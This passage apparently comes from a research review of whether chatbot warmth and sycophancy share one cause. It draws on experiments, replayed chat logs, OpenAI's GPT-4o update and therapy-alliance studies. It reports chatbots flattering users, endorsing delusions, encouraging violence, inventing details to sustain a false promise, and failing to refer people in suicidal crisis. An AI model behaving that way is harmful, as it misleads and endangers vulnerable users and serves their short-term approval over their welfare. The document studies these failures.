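| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three models, the summary had a far larger effect than the conversation it summarised. If knowing the user made a model more agreeable, the full conversation should have worked at least as well. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain, Park and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the user's history did. A model told to tailor its advice may treat that as an instruction to side with the user. This would be a fault in how developers build memory features, and they could correct it without changing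 the assistant's warmth.

The researchers also had Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. Models that understood a student better were not significantly more sycophantic towards that student in the advice test. But when the models explained policy issues, their explanations matched a student's political views more closely if they had worked out those views correctly.

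Conversations about facts and writing tasks that had nothing to do with the student raised sycophancy in some models, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. These increases conflict with the slight fall that Bhattacharjee's team found after technical text, though the two studies used different questions and mostly different models. The Llama result is doubtful because long histories made the model write so much nonsense that the researchers discarded 55% of its unrelated histories and 38% of the students' own.

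The students mainly used the chatbot for coursework and practical questions, so two weeks of use may have created little closeness. This makes the experiment a better test of familiarity than of trust. GPT-5.1 had the same histories and profiles as the other models but did not become significantly more agreeable, so familiarity doesn't have to lead to sycophancy.

### Agreement without trust

Models may also agree with claims in their context, whoever made them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim even when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user. The work concerns factual claims, but the idea extends easily to Dana. Her two months of complaints have given the assistant a lot of evidence against her friends, and nobody in the conversation has defended them. Even without a wish to please her, an assistant might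 approve of her plan for the same reason that it would accept the figures in a report she had pasted in.

The effects of a user's persistence can also be mistaken for the effects of trust. SYCON-Bench and similar tests record whether a model gives way when the user pushes back against its answer. A long relationship gives a user many chances to push back, but a determined stranger can push just as hard within ten minutes. Such tests also suggest that agreement doesn't need much time to develop. Jain, Park and colleagues cite one in which models agreed more often when the user stated a belief at the outset than when the user objected to an answer afterwards.

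### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Homework questions and Reddit quarrels differ greatly from the conversations in which people have come to harm. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Several of the same researchers had argued in a 2025 paper on stigma and inappropriate responses that language models can't safely replace mental health providers. The *DelusionEval* team chose 589 excerpts, usually of about 20 messages, and had newer models write a reply after each user message. The team didn't add these replies to the conversation, so every model received the same text.

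Another model checked the replies for 16 behaviours in five groups. The sycophantic group includes telling users that their ideas have grand significance, and the relationship group includes expressing romantic feelings. The other groups cover delusions, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. The model's classifications matched those of human annotators 77.9% of the time.

The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversations before the excerpt. Among replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 added messages. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two rates may not describe exactly the same people.

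A model can also get worse over a conversation just by copying its earlier replies. Moore and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised relationship behaviours by about 6 points and delusional ones by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Sycophantic behaviours and facilitation of harm showed no clear change.

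The single-disposition hypothesis predicts more affection and less challenge as a bond grows. Persona drift predicts the same, since a devoted companion would behave this way. The flat result for sycophancy is harder to explain with either, because we might expect a model that becomes fonder of its user and more willing to share their delusions to flatter them more as well. The added messages were also long, personal and full of the user's beliefs. Without a comparison like the technical conversations in the profile experiment, nobody can tell which of these features caused the changes in behavior.

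Differences between models suggest that an assistant can fail to discourage harm without being especially sycophantic. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in the test, at 9.9% of replies, and also the least likely to discourage harm, at 5.0%. GPT-5.4 was roughly twice as sycophantic, at about 21%, but discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies. Grok 4.20 fits the single-disposition hypothesis better. It had the highest rates of both relationship behaviours (53.4%) and facilitating harm (11.6%), though generally weak safety training could also explain both rates.

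When GPT-4o answered the excerpts again, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Much of this drop occurred because the researchers had picked excerpts with bad original replies, and a second attempt would usually be better. The original chatbot may also have had instructions and memories of other conversations that the replay lacked. Profiles strongly affected agreement in the other experiments, so the missing memories could matter a good deal.

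### Empathy with and without the delusion

With simulated users, researchers can control more closely what the person believes. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina and colleagues compared users whose distress involved a delusion with users who were only distressed. The delusion made GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B more likely to intervene, but made three smaller open models less likely to.

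The smaller models could recognise the distress when the researchers asked about it directly. In conversation, they kept an empathetic tone but no longer distinguished acknowledging the user's distress from confirming the user's belief. Dana's assistant makes the same mistake if it moves from "these weeks have worn you out" to "you're right to drop them".

GPT-5.5 remained empathetic without going along with the delusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also remained safe, but its replies were more clinical and dismissive. A developer who tested only one of these models could draw the wrong general conclusion about whether safety reduces warmth. These results are difficult to reconcile with warmth and harmful compliance being a single disposition, at least in models of this size. In the smaller models, empathy and endorsement occurred together, but the comparison can't show whether one caused the other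 or whether these models were just less capable.

Long conversations don't push every model in the same direction either. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites an earlier test in which five models' behaviour diverged as context accumulated. In one script from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a user came to believe that the assistant was a soulmate with its own name. One model rejected both the name and the role. When the user later wrote about joining it in its world, it treated this as a possible sign of self-harm and gave contact details for professional help. In another script, a user asked about founding a commune that was really a cult, and every model did badly. The user didn't sound distressed or ask for approval, and the questions looked like ordinary planning, so the failure resembles missed risk more than excessive warmth.

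### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Chatbots often fail to act even when the danger is plain. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they settled on a list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A panel of three models judged whether each reply did them. One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also among the 25 models tested.

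The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Scores varied widely by type of criterion.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identify the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer specific resources or steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
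| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at avoiding offence but much worse at addressing the crisis. Several scored above 85% for compassion but below 50% for de-escalation. Such a reply could easily make a user feel understood without making them any safer.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one of the specified resources or steps. The researchers examined 200 of these cases. In 94.5% of them the model offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply, and in 5.5% it offered none. The advice was mostly generic or incomplete. Longer replies tended to score higher, since they had more room to meet the criteria. After an adjustment for length, the leading model fell to seventh place.

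Rein and colleagues then showed 22 of the models pairs of replies to the same user, one that failed a criterion and one that met it. A model could nearly always pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but otherwise it usually didn't consider that reply the better one. This pattern accounted for 85.0% of the weight that the models had lost, while inability to tell the replies apart accounted for only 4.1%. In some cases the models argued that leaving the resources out had been right. Part of the pattern reflects the length of the replies, and part reflects the clinicians' example replies rather than the missing behaviour. When another model had written the reply that met the criterion, the models preferred it 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%.

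So the models' standards for a good reply differed from the clinicians'. Those standards could have come from training on what people like, since distressed people rarely hope to read a list of helplines, or from training that discourages preachy replies. The near-perfect scores for avoiding moralising fit either explanation, and the test didn't examine how training had shaped the models.

Conversations with several turns scored lower than single messages, at 68.5% against 74.2%. Nearly all of them had just three user turns, and they may have been harder to begin with. The researchers tried to measure whether replies got worse from turn to turn, but the clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more than chance would predict, so they dropped the analysis. They also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges, in which testers deliberately tried to make one Gemini model fail.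 Eighteen contained a violation, most often sycophantic engagement, which appeared in 15 conversations. Ten involved emotional dependency. A determined person can therefore get such replies from that model, but these conversations don't measure how often an ordinary user would.

### Failures that aren't warm

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicidal thoughts. They warn that people may feel dismissed or abandoned when a chatbot withdraws. If excessive warmth were the main problem, we would expect models to cling to people in crisis instead.

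Companion chatbots, which play a particular person or character, should be a good test case because their makers design them for closeness. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster and colleagues compared them with general assistants in conversations with simulated teenagers in trouble. The general assistants failed to refer the teenager to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. The companions failed more often and also showed less empathy. If warmth and harmful compliance were a single disposition, the group that gave less suitable answers should have shown more empathy. But the two groups differ in their underlying models and in how much safety work they received, so the comparison is rough.

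Recent progress also looks piecemeal. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots have improved at detecting open statements of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes tests of eight popular chatbots in which companies' safeguards for suicide didn't extend to most other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. A general change in disposition should have helped with all of these. Training on one topic at a time would leave such gaps, and it could easily miss Dana's plan, which involves no diagnosis or emergency.

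### What simulated users cannot show

A simulated user writes what a trusting person would write without trusting anyone, and the experiment measures how a model responds to that text. This is a fair test of the model, which has only the text to go on in real use as well. The test doesn't measure how Dana would respond, such as whether she would act on the assistant's approval, or whether a frank challenge would make her reconsider or look for a more agreeable chatbot.

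When one model plays the user for another, some of the drift may come from the pairing. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. Each model settled into a characteristic style when talking to a copy of itself, and it pulled other models towards that style. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A model playing a patient could pull an assistant towards its own style in the same way, and a researcher might mistake this for an effect of emotional talk. Lu and colleagues reduced the risk by using three different models as users, but they say their conversations probably don't fully represent real ones.

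Fixed scripts avoid that problem, but the user's next message stays the same whatever the assistant writes, so a good early reply can't change the course of the conversation. In the replays of real chats, the tested model also has to continue from replies that another model wrote, up to about ten in a typical excerpt and many more when the researchers added earlier messages. The tested model's own replies might never have led to the same point.

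The simulated conversations are short as well. The therapy-like ones lasted at most 15 turns, and most of the multi-turn crisis tests had three. Only the replayed chats approach the length of Dana's two months, and they come from 18 people whom the researchers found because something had gone wrong. Experiments that fix one side of the conversation in advance also can't measure how the user and the model influence each other. A warm reply may lead Dana to confide more, and what she confides may then draw the model further from its usual character.

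## Records of real conversations and reported harms

In real conversations, a person reacts to the assistant's replies, but researchers can't hold anything constant. The nearest thing to an experiment happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT for a few days while the people using it stayed the same.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has explained the update twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week after the release, OpenAI said it had aimed to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

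The second account, from 2 May, describes the training. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

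A change in weights alone can produce this effect. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing reply, while users' ratings score the agreeing reply 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction's combined score is higher by 0.12 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.6). If its weight falls to 60%, the agreeing reply's combined score is higher by 0.06 (0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3). Training would then push the model towards agreement, even though each signal still scores the replies as it did before.

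*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained the model had become obsequious, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and users' short-term approval had also helped to train it.

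The episode is good evidence that training can change how much an assistant goes along with people, since ChatGPT's users didn't become more vulnerable or start having longer conversations over one weekend. It is much less clear whether warmth caused the change. OpenAI described the replies as too supportive, and testers remarked on tone, which suggests that warmth and agreement rose together, as the single-disposition hypothesis predicts. But separate rewards for warmth and agreement would have produced the same result.

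Withdrawing the update didn't separate these explanations either, because it reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI had first edited the system prompt, on the Sunday after the release, and says this mitigated much of the harm. If the edit reduced flattery but left the replies just as warm, that would be evidence for separate tendencies, but OpenAI gives no measurements of warmth before or after it. OpenAI also says users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This fits the experiments in which a profile of the user increased agreement more than a long conversation did.

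### What could go wrong in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger and less dramatic sample from Anthropic's records, consisting of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values.

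All three could happen to Dana. Her assistant might agree that her friends secretly despise her, call them toxic, or write the messages that end the friendships. The categories roughly match the three ways of going along with a user: agreeing with a claim, approving a plan, and helping to carry it out.

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations in place of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale.

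Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers point out that at the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion. They also found signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

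The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually validated what the person already thought and seldom made things up. These conversations were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and most of them escalated as users sought validation, received it and built on it.

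In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners toxic or narcissistic and gave instructions such as "block them". Almost all the users in such conversations had asked for a verdict. These replies closely resemble approval of Dana's plan, but they needn't be warm, since a brusque adviser could give the same instructions. The study didn't rate Claude's tone.

The study did rate users' attachment to Claude, and disempowerment potential tended to be more common where attachment was stronger. The single-disposition hypothesis predicts that compliance grows with rapport, but the content of these conversations also varied with attachment. Someone who tells Claude "you understand me better than anyone" is probably more likely to be discussing a relationship than a spreadsheet. The same model also rated attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so one rating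 could have influenced the other.

Potential distortion became more common as users seemed more attached to Claude, more vulnerable, more dependent on it or more inclined to treat it as an authority. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, attachment and deference to authority had the strongest associations with signs of actual distortion. A user who defers to Claude as an infallible expert may follow bad advice without finding it friendly.

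### How users rated those conversations

The withdrawn GPT-4o update had used thumbs-up ratings as a reward, and *Who's in Charge?* gives some idea of which conversations get such ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations on average. The comparison combines moderate and severe cases, so it doesn't show how users rated the severe ones alone.

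Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs. This second result is partly circular, because the user expressing regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases. The difference still matters for training, because users who regret sending a message may give a thumbs-down, but those who still believe in a conspiracy have no reason to.

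People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply to the same message. A user may also have liked Claude's kindness, its confidence or the convenience of a finished script. The ratings are therefore evidence that training on users' approval could reward compliance, but not that warmth is why users approved.

The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would pass this preference on to a model. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers selected the best. This selection changed the rate of disempowering answers little. So a developer can avoid amplifying the bias in raw ratings, but a standard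 preference model won't necessarily correct a model's existing compliance.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months. It also occurred within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Unlike in the GPT-4o episode, the effect of a change in the model can't be separated here from the effect of changes in its users.

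### How many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in a given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a category that also includes people facing abuse, bereavement or financial collapse. Because OpenAI's figure counts people and the Claude study's counts conversations, they don't show which company has more users in distress.

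Both estimates describe users rather than replies, so they don't show how often an assistant endorsed a harmful plan, offered good support or missed the danger. The numbers are more worrying if distressed people also have the longest conversations, since OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

Distress can probably lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that people feel they can't turn to each other because they would be a burden. A chatbot is free and always available, and it doesn't judge them. Someone in this position may write to it for hours because they are already isolated. A link between heavy use and poor mental health would then appear even if the chatbot did no harm, although the chatbot might still make the isolation worse.

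*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a review in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and self-harm. The review also lists possible benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness. It draws on existing research, so it doesn't settle whether the relationships cause these problems or the problems lead people to form the relationships.

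### Chat logs from people who reported harm

The most detailed evidence about harmful conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5.

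The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The withdrawn GPT-4o update can't account for most of what happened, because it was available for only a few days and several people's histories cover more than two years.

The researchers read samples of the logs and then wrote definitions of 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each definition applied. Averaged across the 19 people, 65% of the chatbots' messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. The paper gives two figures for the share of messages with any sign of sycophancy, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

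Some of these rates are probably too high. When human reviewers checked a sample of the model's labels, most reviewers agreed with it on only 4 of the 13 messages it had flagged for grand significance, compared with 15 of 18 for affirmation and 11 of 12 for romantic interest.

The lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and nobody applied the same definitions to the logs of ordinary users. GPT-4o may have affirmed most people about as often. In that case the 65% would describe the chatbot's usual manner and would not by itself explain why these 19 people came to harm, though affirmation could still have been dangerous for them in particular.

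### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Because these messages are sensitive, two researchers checked every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts and 82 with violent thoughts. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
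|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's text gives a rate of 17% for encouraging violence, but its introduction and chart give a third. The 17% figure may be a mistake, since it is close to the rate of discouraging violence.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm much more often than they encouraged it. This fits a supportive assistant that recognizes distress but doesn't do enough about it. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it, which looks more like going along with the user. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill people there. The chatbot told him to try to bring her back first, and then to take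 revenge if he still wanted to. It had adopted the story behind his threat, so persona drift explains this reply at least as well as a tendency to please does.

These percentages are uncertain, partly because a few relationships dominate the results. Only three of the 19 people sent more than four messages with suicidal thoughts, and only two sent that many with violent ones. The researchers also didn't check every chatbot reply by hand, and in the general test, human reviewers agreed with only 3 of 10 labels for facilitating self-harm and 3 of 10 for facilitating violence. The labels may be more accurate right after a user has expressed such thoughts, but the reported rates of encouragement could still be overestimates.

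### Attachment and the length of conversations

Fifteen of the 19 people sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot. In the three messages after one of these, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was conscious. The chatbots seem to have been responding to the users' romantic interest, although in a romantic role-play either side would be expected to behave this way.

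Moore, Anthis and colleagues then tested whether attachment was associated with longer conversations. They counted how many messages followed each message in the same conversation, and compared messages that expressed romantic interest with those that didn't, adjusting for each message's position in the conversation. More than twice as many messages followed when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

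This doesn't mean that a declaration of love made anyone stay. Suppose a user has one conversation of 1,000 messages with declarations scattered through it, and another of ten messages about a recipe. The declarations will predict that many more messages follow, even if the user would have kept writing without them. The paper's conclusion refers to relational themes that "promoted" very long conversations, but its abstract more carefully allows that such themes could promote heavy use or result from it.

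Dana's case could involve both. Loneliness might lead her to write every evening, writing so often might create a bond, and the bond might give her less reason to call a friend. Separating these effects would require following many users from before they became attached, including those who came to no harm.

### How a delusion keeps going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to find out who influences whom in chatbot logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions. A model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

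Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that makes later ones more likely and then fades. For a chatbot's message, in simplified form:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ is the remaining influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's own. Each β sets how strongly the corresponding z acts. A matching equation predicts the user's messages. Each influence fades exponentially, with a half-life measured in turns taken by whoever is being influenced.

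| Direction of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next replies, but the effect soon disappeared. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longer and accumulated. An average influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply, while 0.24 raises them by about a quarter. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo beliefs their users would have developed anyway.

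Mehta and colleagues argue that public discussion has put too much weight on sycophancy and too little on consistency. If a chatbot has called someone a prophet for fifty messages, doing so again is the natural continuation of the conversation, whether or not it would please the user. Persona drift could also look like this, with the model settling into a character and staying there. The single-disposition hypothesis explains the model's quick response to the user better than its long persistence. In Dana's case, two months of replies agreeing that her friends are tiring might affect the next reply more than her latest request for approval does.

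However, the timing of messages is weaker evidence than an experiment. A conversation that stays on one topic for an hour will contain clusters of delusional messages from both sides, so what looks like the chatbot's earlier messages influencing its later ones could be an effect of the topic. The labelling model also received the three previous messages each time, which may have made neighbouring labels too similar. Encouraging delusions to settle the question would be unethical, but researchers could edit a chatbot's earlier replies in a recorded conversation, keep the user's words and see whether the next reply improves.

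### Lawsuits and individual cases

Moore, Anthis and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. The suits allege dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, and the announcement of the suits accused ChatGPT of emotional manipulation and of coaching users towards suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In August 2026, NPR reported that many AI companies were facing suits from the families of people who had died by suicide after long interactions with chatbots. The families allege that the chatbots led to or supported the suicides.

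Those allegations describe different failures. A chatbot that manipulates someone emotionally may be misusing warmth. One that reinforces a delusion is agreeing too readily, and one that coaches a person towards suicide is helping to carry out a plan. All three could occur in the same conversation, but a ruling that a company was liable for one wouldn't show that they share a cause. A complaint also gives only one side's account, usually of a conversation that had one of the worst outcomes.

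NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), which drew on the chat records, describes a woman to whom ChatGPT gave a date, a time and a place near her home for meeting her soulmate. When she visited in advance and couldn't find the bench it had described, ChatGPT said it had the location slightly wrong and named a beach a mile away. It had encouraged her hope with invented details, then changed them to keep the story going when she found evidence against it. This goes well beyond failing to challenge a user. A tendency to please users could explain the promise, and the correction also resembles the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues describe.

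Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025, before the GPT-4o update. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, and the exchange was nearly 1,800 pages long. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Her parents chose not to sue.

Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. In an account collected by the AI Incident Database, she says that it affirmed her daughter's negative thoughts and didn't push back. RNZ titled its interview with her *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. If that is true, the chatbot helped with part of her daughter's plan, but, as with Dana's farewell messages, it could have done so without approving of the plan.

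ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected with someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care. On this evidence, the chatbot's clearest failure was remaining her confidant without bringing in anyone who could help. That is closer to recognising a risk and doing too little about it than to endorsing a plan. Warmth may have made it easier for her to confide, but a colder chatbot with the same response to danger would also have left her family and her therapist unaware.

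## What psychotherapy research and studies of users show

Psychotherapists need their clients to trust them, and they also have to raise things their clients would rather avoid. If warmth always came with compliance, they couldn't do both. Therapy research describes how they do both and how they sometimes fail, and experiments with ordinary users show how people react when an assistant simply agrees with them.

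### Bond, goals and tasks

Researchers call the working relationship between a therapist and a client the therapeutic alliance. Most follow the psychologist Edward Bordin, who in 1979 divided it into three parts. The bond is the liking, trust and respect between the two people. The goals are what the client wants to achieve, and the tasks are the activities that both agree will help, such as keeping a diary of anxious thoughts. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* notes that Bordin described an alliance between a person seeking change and a "change agent", which could also form outside therapy.

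The bond is the part of the alliance closest to warmth. Agreement on goals doesn't require compliance, because a therapist can share Dana's goal of feeling less worn out and still object to her plan to drop her friends. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, warn therapists against automatically accepting a client's goals and tasks, and say that a strong alliance often results from negotiation.

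They give an example adapted from a recorded session with a man in treatment for anxiety. The man says he trusts the therapist, as the expert, to show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him for his trust but says they need a shared understanding of the problem. When the man calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff", the therapist agrees that it is hard work and asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it, without defending the diary or dropping it. It soon emerges that the man is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. An assistant that had agreed the diary was silly would not have learned about these concerns.

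### Whether a good alliance helps

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent samples, published between 1978 and 2017 and covering about 30,000 clients. The correlation between alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy was 0.278, so differences in alliance account for about 8% of the differences in outcome. As a rough illustration, if half of all clients improved and half had a strong alliance, a correlation of that size would mean that 64% of clients with a strong alliance improved, compared with 36% of the others. Only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation. In 23 samples of therapy delivered by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was almost the same (0.275), though later research on teletherapy found a weaker link of about 0.15.

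Researchers still dispute whether the alliance causes the improvement. Clients who are already getting better may simply like their therapists more. An ordinary trial can't settle this because assigning patients to a bad relationship would be unethical. Flückiger and colleagues looked at 66 studies that had adjusted for other influences, such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. The adjustment reduced the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) describes influence in both directions, with a better alliance preceding symptom relief and vice versa.

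These correlations provide little evidence about warmth alone, because most of the questionnaires combine the bond with agreement on the work, and the studies used 39 different measures that overlap only partly. The link also varies between treatments. Two recent samples in the analysis, from trials of dialectical behaviour therapy, had correlations of 0.08 and zero. That treatment deliberately combines acceptance with pressure to change. A developer therefore can't cite the alliance research to argue that a warmer assistant will help users more.

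### Conflict and repair

Challenging a client does not always destroy trust, so a therapist who wants to keep a client does not have to avoid it. Therapists call a breakdown in the alliance between therapist and client a rupture. In a confrontation rupture, the client or therapist moves against the other, for example by complaining about the treatment. In a withdrawal rupture, one of them pulls away from the other or from the work of therapy. A client may fall silent, change the subject, or agree with everything to get the session over with.

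Ruptures in the therapeutic alliance tend to go with worse outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.21, but it covered only four studies with 301 clients and couldn't separate the ruptures that therapists had repaired from those they hadn't.

Therapy tends to have better outcomes when ruptures in the relationship between therapist and client are repaired. The therapist usually starts by inviting the client to talk about what went wrong, taking the client's experience seriously and accepting part of the blame. According to *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders*, an analysis of 11 studies and 1,314 people found a correlation of 0.29 between repair and outcome. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* cites evidence that clients whose ruptures were repaired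 did better than clients who had no rupture at all. But the conflict may not have caused the improvement, since clients who stay to repair a rupture may have been more committed from the start. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that training therapists in repair had no statistically significant effect on their clients' outcomes.

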